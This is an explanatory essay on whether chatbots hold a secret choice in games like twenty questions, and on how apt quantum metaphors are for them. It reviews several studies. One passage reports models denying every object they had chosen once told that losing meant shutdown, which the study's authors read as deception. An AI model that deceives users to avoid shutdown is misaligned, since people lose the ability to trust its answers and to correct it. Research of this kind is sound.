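Most readers know the word "superposition" from physics, but Shanahan and colleagues define it as "a distribution over all possible simulacra". A distribution is a list of possibilities with a probability for each. In a quantum superposition, the numbers attached to the possibilities can be negative, so possibilities can cancel out when they combine. The two also differ in whether they can be sampled again. Regenerating a reply works because the software can restore the conversation exactly as it was, which a physicist can't do with a single photon in an unknown state.

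### Why quantum possibilities can cancel

Ordinary probability describes a coin under a cup. The coin has landed heads or tails, nobody has looked, and each result has a probability of one half. Quantum mechanics instead gives each possible result a number called an amplitude, which can be negative or complex. The square of its absolute value is the probability of finding that result. In *PHYS771 Lecture 9*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson presents quantum mechanics as probability theory generalised to allow minus signs.

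Suppose that a photon, a particle of light, can travel by route A or route B. A half-silvered mirror, which reflects half of the light and lets the other half through, changes its amplitudes as follows:

- A photon on route A gets an amplitude of 1/√2 for A and 1/√2 for B.
- A photon on route B gets an amplitude of −1/√2 for A and 1/√2 for B.

The photon starts on route A and meets the mirror, which leaves it with an amplitude of 1/√2 for each route. Each amplitude squares to ½, so detectors on the two routes would find the photon on each route half the time. If there are no detectors and the routes meet at a second mirror of the same kind, the amplitude for coming out at A is 1/√2 × 1/√2 from route A plus 1/√2 × (−1/√2) from route B, which is ½ − ½ = 0. The amplitude for coming out at B is ½ + ½ = 1, so the photon always comes out at B.

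The result would be different if the photon were like the coin, already on one route without our knowing which. A photon on route A has an even chance of coming out at A or B, and so does a photon on route B, because squaring removes the minus sign. Averaging the two cases gives a probability of one half for each exit.

| Before the second mirror | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| On route A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
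| On route B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mixture: on one route or the other, with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Superposition: equal amplitudes for both routes | 0 | 1 |

The American physicist John Wheeler describes the same arrangement in *Law Without Law* (Wheeler, 1983). When the second mirror is in place, one counter clicks for every photon and the counter next to it doesn't click, because the two routes reinforce each other at the first counter and cancel at the second. A photon that had taken only one route would not behave like this. When the mirror is removed, about half a million out of a million photons reach each counter.

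A chatbot's characters combine as a mixture. The probability of each next token is a weighted average over the characters, so it lies between the lowest and highest probabilities they give it. In the earlier example, the patient assistant would make a cutting remark 2 per cent of the time and the sarcastic one 40 per cent. If the patient one has a weight of 90 per cent and the sarcastic one 10 per cent, the chance of the remark is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 5.8 per cent. Changing the weights can move the chance anywhere between 2 and 40 per cent, but not to zero. In the bottom row of the table, two routes that each give A an even chance combine to give it no chance, which cannot happen with an average.

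The physicist Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, makes the same distinction for the meanings of words. Some older language systems represented "bank" by a single vector, a list of numbers that was roughly a weighted average of the vectors for its senses, such as the financial institution and the edge of a river. The weights are frequencies, which are never negative, add up to 1, and are not squared to get probabilities, so he concludes that the average is not a quantum superposition. His argument is about words, but the weights on a chatbot's characters are of the same kind. He also builds a toy version of attention, a central mechanism of language models, that has complex amplitudes and a squaring rule, to show what an ordinary model would need before phases could matter.

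Positive and negative numbers do cancel inside a neural network, but only while it calculates how probable each word is. The resulting probabilities of "kettle" and "toaster" can't cancel each other, so the two words don't interfere. Researchers who study the inside of networks also use "superposition" for an unrelated idea, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions.

### Copying, measuring and collapse

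In a bare chat, the state that carries over from one turn to the next is text. Anyone can copy it, and given the copy, the model will assign the same probabilities to each possible continuation as it would given the original. Quantum states generally can't be copied. Wheeler's *Information, Physics, Quantum* (1989) cites a proof by Wootters and Zurek that a photon cannot be cloned.

Suppose a machine copies a photon on route A into two photons on A, and a photon on B into two on B. Quantum operations act on each term of a sum separately, so the machine turns the superposition A + B into AA + BB, which is a linked pair. Two true copies would be (A + B)(A + B), which also contains AB and BA.

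The no-cloning theorem applies to unknown states. A physicist who knows how a photon was prepared can prepare more in the same state. Regenerating a chatbot's reply is similar, because the context fully determines the probabilities of what follows. So being able to try again from the same starting point doesn't by itself distinguish a chatbot from a quantum system.

The difference in measurement is sharper. Measuring one photon gives one result and generally changes its state, so a single photon can't reveal the amplitudes. Wheeler adds that using equipment to measure an electron's position accurately rules out measuring its momentum at the same time. Whoever runs a chatbot's model can print the probability of every possible next token without drawing one, which leaves the context unchanged. A user can also ask "Is it alive?" in one copy of the conversation and "Does it have wheels?" in another.

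Shanahan and colleagues call the drawing of a token a "collapse" of the superposition of possible tokens to a single one. In physics, collapse is puzzling because the equation that describes how a quantum system changes contains no step at which one possibility becomes the actual one, and physicists still disagree about whether such a step occurs. A chatbot presents no such puzzle, because the software picks one of the possible tokens at random.

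"Collapse" also describes a slower process in the paper. In its example of a chatbot that believes itself under threat, the superposition of theories about what "I" refers to collapses "into a narrower and narrower distribution" as the conversation continues. This is the ordinary effect of evidence. On average, new dialogue narrows the range of characters that fit, but a surprising line can widen it. When the sarcastic remark turned 90 per cent patient and 10 per cent sarcastic into 31 and 69, the distribution became less concentrated. In twenty questions, the set of possible objects can only shrink as long as the answers are consistent, so the game makes the narrowing of characters look steadier than it is.

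### The multiverse of continuations

The other borrowed word is "multiverse". Reynolds and McDonell compare the tree of possible continuations to Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, and there is no collapse. An observer in one branch can no longer see or influence the others. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* reports the same comparison in Janus's work, where each possible future takes up a share of the multiverse according to its probability.

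The comparison conveys well how quickly the alternatives multiply, and that sampling follows only one of them. But in the many-worlds interpretation the other branches are as real as this one, while a continuation that nobody has sampled is only a possibility. No one has computed its later words, and no copy of the conversation is going on there.

The branches that someone has sampled differ from Everett's in the opposite way, because people can inspect them, whereas no one in Everett's multiverse can visit the branch where a measurement came out differently. In this respect the tree is much more like a writer's folder of drafts. The writing tool that Reynolds and McDonell built let an author return to an abandoned branch, move text between branches, and merge two storylines by giving one passage two parents. Shanahan and colleagues likewise mention users "revisiting alternative branches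 at leisure".

### Wheeler's surprise version of twenty questions

Decades before ChatGPT, Wheeler used twenty questions to explain quantum physics. In the usual game, one guest leaves the room while the others agree on a word, then comes back and questions them in turn. As Wheeler tells it in *Law Without Law*, he was the fourth to leave, and the others kept him waiting for a very long time. When he returned, everyone was smiling. The answers came quickly at first, then more and more slowly, though each was only a yes or a no. At last he asked whether the word was "cloud". The answer was yes, and everyone burst out laughing.

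The guests had agreed not to choose a word. Each could answer yes or no as he pleased, but he had to have in mind a word that fitted his answer and all the earlier ones.

Wheeler had assumed that the word was already in the room, just as physicists once assumed that an electron has a position and a momentum before anyone measures them. His questions helped bring the word into being, and different questions would have led to a different word. He summarizes this in the 1989 paper as "No question, no answer". But he only partly controlled the outcome, because the other guests' answers did much to determine the word. The rule that every answer must fit some word corresponds to the consistency between different people's observations in physics.

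Wheeler admits that the comparison "misses much". The game has few players and ends quickly, while observation continues, and it is hard to say where the community of observers begins and ends. A more important omission for the comparison with chatbots is that possibilities at the party don't cancel each other out, as they can in quantum mechanics. The guests make ordinary choices, which ordinary probability describes completely. The story shows how questioning can bring an answer into being, which doesn't require quantum mechanics.

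For the same reason, Wheeler's party game is a closer model of a chatbot than of an electron. Only the earlier answers pass from one guest to the next, just as only the visible conversation passes between turns in a bare chat. Each guest thinks of a word, but the next guest doesn't know it and has to find another that fits. Something similar happened in the game of hangman in which Gemini 3's reasoning named GALAXY on one turn and JUNGLE on a later one. The growing delay at the party also fits the comparison, since players without a fixed object have to do extra checking. Shanahan and colleagues don't cite Wheeler, although their game has almost the same structure, with one chatbot answering in place of all the guests.

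A transcript of Wheeler's game couldn't prove that the guests had no word, because guests who had agreed on "cloud" might have given the same answers. Experiments on pairs of separated particles provide stronger evidence. Their results agree more closely than they could if each particle carried fixed answers, unless some influence passes between the particles faster than light or the experimenters' choices of measurement are not independent of the particles. For chatbots, the evidence has to come from something other than a transcript, such as regenerating a response or knowing what the software stores.

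### What the word suggests to a reader

A 10 per cent probability for the sarcastic assistant means that the next words will be a little more cutting on average than the patient assistant's would be. It doesn't imply that a crowd of characters is awake inside the network, competing to speak. A reader may imagine this because people often explain quantum superposition with a cat that is alive and dead at once. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents such characters at all.

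A chatbot's software draws its tokens whether or not anyone reads them, so the user's attention doesn't determine the result. The physics vocabulary can suggest otherwise, because popular accounts of quantum mechanics often say that looking at a system puts it into a definite state. Wheeler rejects this even for physics. He writes that consciousness has nothing to do with the quantum process, which ends with an irreversible physical record such as the blackening of a grain in a photographic emulsion. A chatbot's draw, by contrast, can be undone, because deleting the token from the context restores the earlier probabilities.

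Shanahan and colleagues have a fair defence against all of this, because they define superposition as a distribution in the same sentence that applies it to characters. A careful reader of that sentence should not expect interference. The definition is less help to people who meet the idea second-hand, and the words "collapse" and "multiverse" a few lines later encourage the physics reading that it was meant to exclude.

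"Superposition" does have one advantage over "distribution". When people say there is a 60 per cent chance that a letter has arrived, they usually mean that it has or hasn't and they don't know which. A reader could easily take a distribution over kettles and toasters the same way, as uncertainty about an object the chatbot has already chosen. "Superposition" helps prevent that misreading, because people associate it with questions that have no settled answer yet. Comparing the chatbot to a die that nobody has thrown would make the same point without the physics, and would also correctly suggest that the process can be repeated.

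The twenty-questions argument doesn't depend on the word "superposition". None of the eight steps set out earlier uses it, and replacing it with "distribution" throughout the 2023 paper would leave the reasoning about the hidden object unchanged.

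## Do models keep a secret choice when tested?

Shanahan and colleagues described their game of twenty questions without playing it. Other researchers have since run versions of it on real models, mostly ones released in 2024 and 2025. The models usually don't behave as though they had made a secret choice. The researchers disagree about why, and some of their tests measure something other than whether a model made a choice.

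### Asking outright

The simplest test is to ask a model, without playing the game, whether its secret number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on up to 10. As explained earlier, the ten rates of yes should add up to 1. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran this check on 17 models in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, another version of the study that introduced the check.

Seven of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never said yes in 2,000 trials. Another five had totals of about 0.2 or less. The late player would also reach a total of 1, so these models fail even by that standard. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models are estimating how likely a human guess is to be right. A one-in-ten guess is probably wrong, so a model that nearly always gives the most likely reply will say no to all ten numbers.

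The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the required total of 1 for the range 1 to 10, but Huang and colleagues also tested other ranges. The total was 2.18 for 1 to 3, so the model said yes to each number about 73 per cent of the time on average. It was 1.6 for 1 to 5, 0.92 for 1 to 7 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. Either kind of player would keep the total at 1 for every range, so the result for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence.

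### Asking after every turn

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Yifan Luo, Kangping Xu and colleagues measured whether a model's secret choice stays the same as a game goes on, which a single question can't show. One model secretly picked one of ten items, and a second model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The items were numbers between 0 and 99 in one version and named things from various categories in the other. Each named thing had a list of attributes for the first model to answer from.

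Each item had an index from 0 to 9. After each turn, the experimenters copied the dialogue and added the privileged user's question to the copy. The model had to ignore everything else and reply with the index of its pick. The experimenters set the temperature to 0 for this question where possible.

The table shows the share of turns on which the model named a different item than on the previous turn. "With reasoning" means the model wrote a reasoning trace before it replied.

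| Model | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

For every model, at least 94 per cent of the reported dialogues contained a change. Reasoning made the named item less stable in some cases and more stable in others. Luo and colleagues guess that reasoning models overthink the simple number game, but Claude's results show the opposite pattern, which they leave for future work.

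Claude's 100 per cent is also odd because a model that named one of ten items at random would repeat its previous answer about a tenth of the time. Claude changed its answer on every turn of every dialogue, more often than chance would predict, which may come from a quirk of the prompt or the scoring.

The sample is also small. The percentages and standard deviations for whole dialogues are consistent with 21 dialogues per model in most of the number results and 41 in most of the others. These dialogues were not independent, because the experimenters branched them from shared openings to form a tree. A tree built the way they describe has 21 endings if it has ten levels and 41 if it has twenty, so each figure may come from a single game and its branches.

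### How much did the answers move?

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the probabilities of the ten items changed from one turn to the next. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Unlike the table above, it shows whether a change of answer came with a large or small shift in the probabilities.

If a model shifted from 99 per cent on one item to 99 per cent on another, the divergence for that turn would be about 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 named a different thing on 38 per cent of turns, so shifts of that size would produce an average of about 1.7. The reported average is 0.09, so in most of these changes no item can have been far ahead. At a temperature of 0 the model names whichever item is leading, and a single question can erase a lead of one or two percentage points. GPT-4o's averages, 0.66 and 0.75, allow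 for larger shifts, but they are also well below what complete shifts from one item to another would produce.

The researchers then tried to remove the problem by training Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on 1,009 dialogues from the number game that contained no outward contradictions. One training method penalised the model whenever its probabilities moved away from those at the first probe. This cut the share of turns with a change from 37 to 14 per cent, but 95 per cent of dialogues still contained at least one change.

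A second method trained the model on its replies to the probes with an ordinary prediction loss. The researchers judge it a failure because changes still occurred on 32 per cent of turns. But it left fewer dialogues with any change, 76 per cent. It also reduced the average divergence from 3.30 to 0.47, compared with 1.41 for the method they prefer, so which method worked better depends on the measure.

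A more serious problem is that the paper's text and table disagree about how to read the score for outward contradictions. The text defines it as the share of dialogues without a violation, so a higher score would be better, but the table marks lower scores as better. GPT-4o scored 0 in both games, which means it contradicted itself in every dialogue under the text's definition and in none under the table's. The discussion of DeepSeek-V3.1 supports the table, because it describes the drop in the model's score from 81 to 29 in the number game, when the model reasoned, as a reduction in violations.

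On that reading, though, the preferred training method looks much worse. The trained Qwen model scored 100, which means it contradicted itself in every dialogue. It had learned to reply more steadily to the probe, but not to give consistent yes-or-no answers.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The introduction gives the share of turns with a change as 16.77 per cent to "over 50%", the results section gives 17.37 to 100 per cent, and the table gives 11.05 to 100 per cent. The paper never defines "Once Drift Rate", the measure behind its claim that nearly every dialogue contained a change, although the name makes the meaning fairly clear. The researchers could not set the temperature to 0 for some reasoning models, including Claude's, so random sampling may account for some of the changes in those rows. None of this alters the basic finding that the named item kept changing, but the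 exact rates deserve little weight.

### Was there a choice to begin with?

Luo and colleagues describe these changes as drift in the model's belief about its target, which assumes that the model had a target at the start. Shkolnikov considers this description a case of deferred commitment, his term for taking a later report as proof of an earlier choice. He argues that the model had made no earlier choice from which its answer could drift.

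He tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the two open models from his equipment-log experiment. He gave each model a list of ten two-digit numbers, indexed from 0 to 9, and told it to choose one secretly and reply DONE. A script supplied that reply and the answers to five yes-or-no questions. At six points between the opening and the last question, he asked which option the model had chosen and recorded the probabilities of the ten indexes. The models' answers were spread over the ten options.

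In a comparison condition, he added the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" to the instructions. This written choice received about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When he asked for the number itself instead of its index, both models gave the right one in all 160 cases.

Without the added sentence, the answers changed from probe to probe much as they had in the earlier study, but with it they almost never changed. The probe can therefore detect a stable choice when the context contains one, which makes its failure to find one without the added sentence more informative. Luo and colleagues also write that targets shift unless the target is in the model's context. The two sides agree about how the models behave, but disagree about whether to call it a belief that drifts or the absence of a choice.

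Shkolnikov also picked an option by sampling and placed it in the conversation history. The models' later answers followed that pick in about 99 per cent of branches. Once the random pick was in the text, the models treated it the same way as a choice assigned in the instructions.

He also asked the models to complete a sentence beginning "I chose index N because", and their explanations again matched whichever choice had entered the history. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason for it (that 8 is an even-numbered option), the models repeated that reason. A chatbot that explains why it picked a kettle will therefore sound equally convincing whether the reason came before or after the pick.

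Several control conditions tested other explanations. In one, the instructions mentioned a choice from a previous, finished game, to see whether the model would tend to answer with any index in the context. In another, the model relayed the answers of a different player, who had made the choice. A third replaced the informative questions with five that were true of every option, so the dialogue ruled none of them out. He reports the same overall pattern in his controls for wording, distraction and the form of the answer.

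He also copied the privileged-user instruction from the earlier study. The instruction changed the answers mainly when the context contained no choice, which suggests that some of the measured drift depends on how the experimenter asks. He first drew a different conclusion about this instruction but retracted it after finding that his analysis had compared the wrong records.

The experiment is limited to one set of ten numbers and one planted index, and is reported in a preprint by one researcher. The preprint describes the answers in the unplanted condition only as spread out and leaves the probabilities to an online repository, so a reader of the paper can't tell whether the spread was even or whether two or three numbers dominated. By the last question, the scripted answers are consistent only with index 8, so a model could arrive at 8 by working through them without reading any note.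 The comparison between the planted and unplanted conditions therefore depends on the earlier probes.

His central claim rests on the earlier argument that, in a bare chat, runs with identical text can't contain different choices, so it doesn't depend on these numbers. The impossibility theorem of Baldelli and colleagues rests on the same argument.

The earlier study is still relevant to a different kind of commitment. A model might have a stable tendency to favour one item without having recorded it anywhere, and it would then give the same answer after each turn. The same question followed every turn, so the question alone can't explain why the answer kept changing. For the models that ran at a temperature of 0, the changes are evidence against a stable tendency as well as against a secret choice. This evidence is weaker for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose probabilities barely moved.

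### Denying a choice that is on record

If a written choice settles the answer so reliably, a model should stick to it even when it has a reason not to. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The model had to choose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear. On every turn it wrote its chosen object in a labelled field, followed by its reasoning and its answer. It received these fields in the history on later turns, so its choice was secret only within the fiction of the game.

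The user first asked questions whose answer was yes for every object on the list, such as whether people can eat it. The experimenters then made one copy of the conversation for each object and asked in each copy whether that object was the chosen one. They counted the games in which the model said no in every copy. They ran the model at temperature 0 and repeated each game with the list in every possible order.

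Without pressure, none of the models ever denied all the objects. When the instructions added that answering yes to such a question would lose the game, the rate of these denials rose to 1.28 per cent for Gemini and 0.32 per cent for Qwen. When they added that losing meant immediate shutdown, it rose to 26.72 per cent for Gemini and 42 per cent for Qwen. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 0 throughout.

The result without pressure contrasts with the number test, in which two versions of GPT-4o said no to all ten numbers every time. The tests differ in more than the record, but their results differ in the direction Shkolnikov would predict. The measure is also lenient because it counts only total denial as a failure, so a model that said yes to both the apple and the pear would pass.

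Marioriyad and colleagues interpret the denials under threat as deception, meaning that the model refuses to admit to the object it has chosen. But their design also allows for the model switching objects to avoid losing, as a cheating human player might. The model writes its selected object afresh on each turn, so it could write "banana" in the copy that asks about the apple and "apple" in the copy that asks about the banana, and truthfully answer no in both. No single answer would then be a lie about the object in the field. The published rates are based only on the answers, so they can't distinguish switching from lying. On either explanation, the record of the choice no longer determined the answer once the prompt included a threat.

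### Long games and contradictions

Other tests look for contradictions instead of asking for the secret. Huang and colleagues told a model to imagine an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with familiar things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or shorter than a pencil. They stopped at the first contradiction. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without a contradiction in 27 of 200 trials. In the rest, it most often contradicted itself after 30 to 40 questions.

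The authors attribute the failures to the growing list of earlier answers that a player without an object has to check. They tested this explanation by naming the object in every question, so the model no longer had to remember or invent anything. Failures fell from 173 to 158 out of 200 trials. They call this a substantial reduction, but the model still contradicted itself in 79 per cent of trials.

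Most of the failures must therefore have some cause other than a missing choice. Giving the model the correct rankings of the reference objects didn't help either. Failures rose to 194, and with both kinds of help they were still at 145. A model that can't answer consistently about an object it can read in the question will fail this game whether or not it has chosen anything, so the contradictions are poor evidence about whether it has made a choice.

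Hoza (2025), in *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, asks a model to think of a number between 100 and 1000, apply some simple arithmetic to it and announce only the result. After up to 9 yes-or-no questions, or 11 for GPT-3.5, the model has to reveal the number and the arithmetic. Averaged over seven styles of instruction, the reveal was correct 21 per cent of the time for GPT-4, 32 per cent for GPT-3.5, 45 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 49 per cent for GPT-4o.

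Hoza expected a collapse after five to seven questions and didn't find one, which he takes as a sign of resilience. But different secrets can give the same announced result. In his sample conversation, the model announces 1560, answers that the number's first digit is even, and finally reveals 390 multiplied by 4. The arithmetic is right, but the first digit of 390 is odd. A player who chose the secret only at the end could have worked backwards from the answers to 260 multiplied by 6, which also makes 1560 and begins with an even digit. So success in this game can't show whether a player remembered the secret or worked one out at the end.

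The same objection applies to the most impressive successes in this literature. Huang and colleagues adapted a mathematical magic trick in which the player thinks of four numbers, duplicates and shuffles them in a prescribed way, and ends up with two numbers that must be equal. Without written reasoning, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o produced equal numbers in 3 of 150 trials. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was the best model without reasoning, with equal numbers in 39 trials. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini produced equal numbers in 145 trials and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150.

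The chatbot's earlier replies in this trick are stock lines such as "Got it!" and contain no numbers. A reasoning model can pick four numbers in its trace at the end, work through the steps there, and answer correctly, even though it chose the numbers only after the user asked for the result. The low scores without reasoning are more informative. Those models had no numbers to shuffle, and they also failed to notice that the two answers had to match.

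Some models say that they have nothing in mind. OpenAI's o1 refused to play Hoza's game or claimed it couldn't remember a number, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted partway through a game of hangman with Baldelli and colleagues that it had no word written down. These admissions happen to match how a bare chat works, but they are no better as evidence than a claim to have chosen a kettle, because the model generated them after the question arrived too.

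### What replies cannot show

All of these experiments examine what a model says or how likely it is to say it, so they would miss anything the network might represent internally without affecting its next words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers told Claude models to think about a particular word while writing an unrelated sentence, and measured how strongly the network represented the word as it wrote. The representation was stronger than the baseline in every model. In Claude Opus 4.1 it faded back to the baseline by the network's final layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence.

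A model can thus keep representing a concept without mentioning it. In those experiments, however, the instruction included the word, so it was already in the context. In twenty questions, the user asks the model to choose an object but doesn't name one.

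## Could a model be committed without writing anything down?

At temperature 0, a chatbot gives the same reply to the same conversation every time, so if it names a kettle when the user asks what the object is, it will name a kettle on every regeneration. This can make the kettle seem settled from the moment the user typed "think of an object", even though the word had not yet appeared in the conversation. The objection also covers ordinary sampling, because software usually calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. With a fixed seed, the user's messages determine the whole conversation.

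### Repeatable answers

A pocket calculator shows 391 whenever someone enters 17 × 23. Its design settles the result of every sum it can do, but nobody thinks it had 391 in mind before anyone pressed a key. A chatbot at temperature 0 is also a fixed function, which assigns one reply to each possible conversation. Having an object in mind requires more than that. If a player is thinking of a kettle, all the replies fit a kettle, whatever the user asks.

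The late player from the four-animal game can be perfectly repeatable without having this property. At temperature 0, as in the earlier example, it names the dog if the user asks for the animal straight away, but it says no to "Is it a dog?" and would also say no if asked about the cat, the eagle or the salmon. If the user first asks whether the animal is a mammal, the player says yes, which raises the dog's probability to 4/7, and it then says yes to "Is it a dog?". No animal fits all of these replies.

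A commitment has to constrain the model's answers to other questions and stay the same when the reveal question is reworded. Real models often don't meet these conditions, even without random sampling. In tests by Yifan Luo and colleagues, the item the model named kept changing from turn to turn at temperature 0.

Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, answer the version of the objection that relies on a fixed seed. In their example, a user asks a chatbot to choose rock, paper or scissors in secret, the chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user asks what it chose. A seed produces a fixed list of random numbers, which the software uses up as it draws tokens. If the user asks a harmless extra question before the reveal, the software uses a later number for the reveal, so the chatbot may say "scissors" where it would have said "rock". Changing "what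 did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" could do the same, because it alters the probabilities to which the software applies the number. A person who had chosen rock would say "rock" in every case. Jahrens and Martinetz illustrate this with ordinary sampled continuations of a ChatGPT-4 conversation, so their claim about seeds rests on reasoning, which seems right.

Researchers who try to find when a model made its decision can make the same mistake. Stopping a model partway through a reply at temperature 0 and letting it finish from there doesn't show that the answer was already settled, even if it comes out the same. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that it always will. At each step the most probable token is the one the model produced the first time, so the restarted reply repeats the original word for word. This would happen even if "yes"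 and "no" had been almost tied until the last token.

Shkolnikov suggests a better setup, in which the software runs the whole game at temperature 0 and samples only the reply to the reveal question. Any difference between the answers must then come from that final sampling step.

### What carries over between turns

When the network processes the words "think of an object", it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Its calculations for later tokens use these activations, and chat software often stores them so they don't have to be recomputed. The activations from the opening are therefore still available twenty questions later, and they could make the network more likely to answer "kettle".

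But those activations depend only on the tokens up to that point, so apart from tiny numerical differences, they are the same in every regeneration, every branch and every new game that opens with the same words. If they single out the kettle in one run, they do so in all of them.

Jahrens and Martinetz put this formally. The internal state after t tokens is a function of those tokens, Stateₜ = f(X₁, …, Xₜ), and it follows that

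I(Stateₜ; Yₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ) = 0

where Yₜ is the output. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the state reveals about the output to someone who already knows the text. It is zero, so in principle the activations add nothing to what the text already determines.

They define a thought as hidden information that influences the output probabilities and is not a deterministic function of the visible input, and conclude that current models can't have thoughts. The definition deliberately excludes reflexes, personal biases and character traits, so the conclusion doesn't settle whether a fixed leaning could count as a commitment.

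A model's activations can carry content that it doesn't write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude models to think about one word while writing an unrelated sentence, and the models' activations represented that word. In most of those models, however, the word's representation was also above the baseline when the prompt told them not to think about it. When the researchers replaced the instruction with an incentive, such as a reward for thinking about aquariums, the gap between the two cases shrank or disappeared. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the word's presence in the prompt.

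### The impossibility theorem and its gap

Baldelli and colleagues turn the argument from identical text into a theorem, whose core appeared earlier in the example of the animal that may or may not bark. Whether it leaves room for a constant secret depends on the exact definitions:

- A *public-only chat agent* draws each reply from probabilities that depend only on the visible history and the latest message, written yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
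- A *private state interactive task* requires the agent to choose a secret s privately from a set D at the start. A deterministic rule R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) then gives the correct reply to every message.
- An agent has *hidden-state consistency* if, for some fixed secret s in D, every reply it gives is the one that the rule requires.
- An agent has *public underdetermination* if at least one other secret stays compatible with the history until the rules of the task single out s.

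According to the theorem, no public-only chat agent can guarantee both properties when D has at least two members. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a point in the game at which two secrets, s and s′, both fit the history.
2. Take a question to which the rule requires different replies for s and s′.
3. A consistent agent must give one reply if its secret is s and the other if its secret is s′.
4. The history is the same in both cases, so the agent's reply probabilities are the same too, and it can't be certain to give each of two different replies.

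Identical histories imply identical probabilities, by the definition of a public-only agent. Some tasks that fit the definition may have no question that separates the two secrets, but any game that allows a reveal question has one. The difficulty is the phrase "if its secret is s′", which assumes that the same agent, after the same history, could have had either secret. The definition of consistency requires only that it have some fixed secret.

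An agent's weights, the internal numbers set by training, could make "planet" its secret word in every game of hangman. Suppose it answers every guess truthfully. With "planet" fixed, its rule for replying depends only on the history and the latest message, so the agent is public-only. Its replies are also consistent with one fixed secret. After the user guesses the letter A, the board shows six spaces with an A in the third, which "orange" and "stable" also fit, so the secret is still open to anyone reading the game. The proof doesn't apply to this agent because it never has "orange" as its secret after the same history.

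Baldelli and colleagues come close to describing this agent. In their hangman games, the larger GPT-OSS model revealed "planet" as its secret far more often than any other word, and the smaller one favoured "python". In the game where the chatbot plays a patient with a hidden illness, two models kept returning to sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease. They note that, with a fixed prompt and no random sampling, a model would settle on a single secret. They present this as a lack of variety and don't discuss it as an exception to the theorem.

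The theorem has a possible defence. Baldelli and colleagues restate public underdetermination as the requirement that the public history does not "uniquely determine" the secret. If that covers what someone with a copy of the model could work out, then "planet" is determined from the start, since anyone could copy the conversation and ask for the word. The theorem still holds on this reading, but it implies that a public-only agent can hide a secret from the user and not from someone who can run the same model on the same text.

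The other repair is to require that the secret could have differed between runs with identical text. Suppose s and s′ both have some probability of being the secret after the same history. An agent without private state can't make its reply depend on which one is the secret. Yet consistency requires it to give the reply for s with certainty and also the reply for s′ with certainty, which is impossible when the two replies differ. This proof has no gap, and it rules out a run-specific commitment.

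The table compares three players. All of them produce games in which every answer fits the object named at the end.

| Player | All branches of a game fit one object | The named object can differ between games with the same text | Possible in a bare chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late player | No | Yes | Yes |
| Player with a constant secret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Player with a run-specific secret | Yes | Yes | No |

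The constant secret is a poor substitute for many purposes. A hangman host that always picks "planet" will lose a second game against the same player, and a chatbot that always plays rock will lose to anyone who has played it before. Baldelli and colleagues are right that a good host needs something beyond the visible conversation.

Jahrens and Martinetz propose a way to commit a model to a choice without a written note. They would give the network a random vector at the start of each conversation and train it to tie each vector to one unspoken choice. One vector would lead to rock in every branch of its conversation, and another to scissors. The choice would then be specific to that run, although no text recorded it. They have not built such a model and leave the tests to future work.

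### Commitment as a disposition

A constant secret is an example of a dispositional commitment, a stable tendency to give one answer, and others consistent with it, though no text records the answer. The idea is useful only if it makes predictions. If a model is committed to a kettle in this sense, then from a given point in the conversation:

- regenerating the reveal gives a kettle nearly every time, under any neutral wording of the question;
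- "Is it a kettle?" gets a yes and "Is it a toaster?" gets a no, each in its own branch;
- every other question gets the answer that is true of a kettle, in whatever order the user asks;
- a new game with the same text leads to a kettle again.

A model that passes only the reveal test has a preferred word, which is much weaker than a commitment to that word. The larger GPT-OSS model strongly favoured "planet", but it often confirmed other words that fitted the board when Baldelli and colleagues suggested them.

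A committed model must also meet Huang and colleagues' rule that its rates of yes add up to 1, with one number accounting for nearly all of the total. A model committed to 7 should almost always say yes to 7 and almost never to the other numbers, but GPT-4o only leaned towards 7. Huang and colleagues describe such leanings as human-like and call one of them the "Blue-Seven" phenomenon, after the colour and number people tend to pick.

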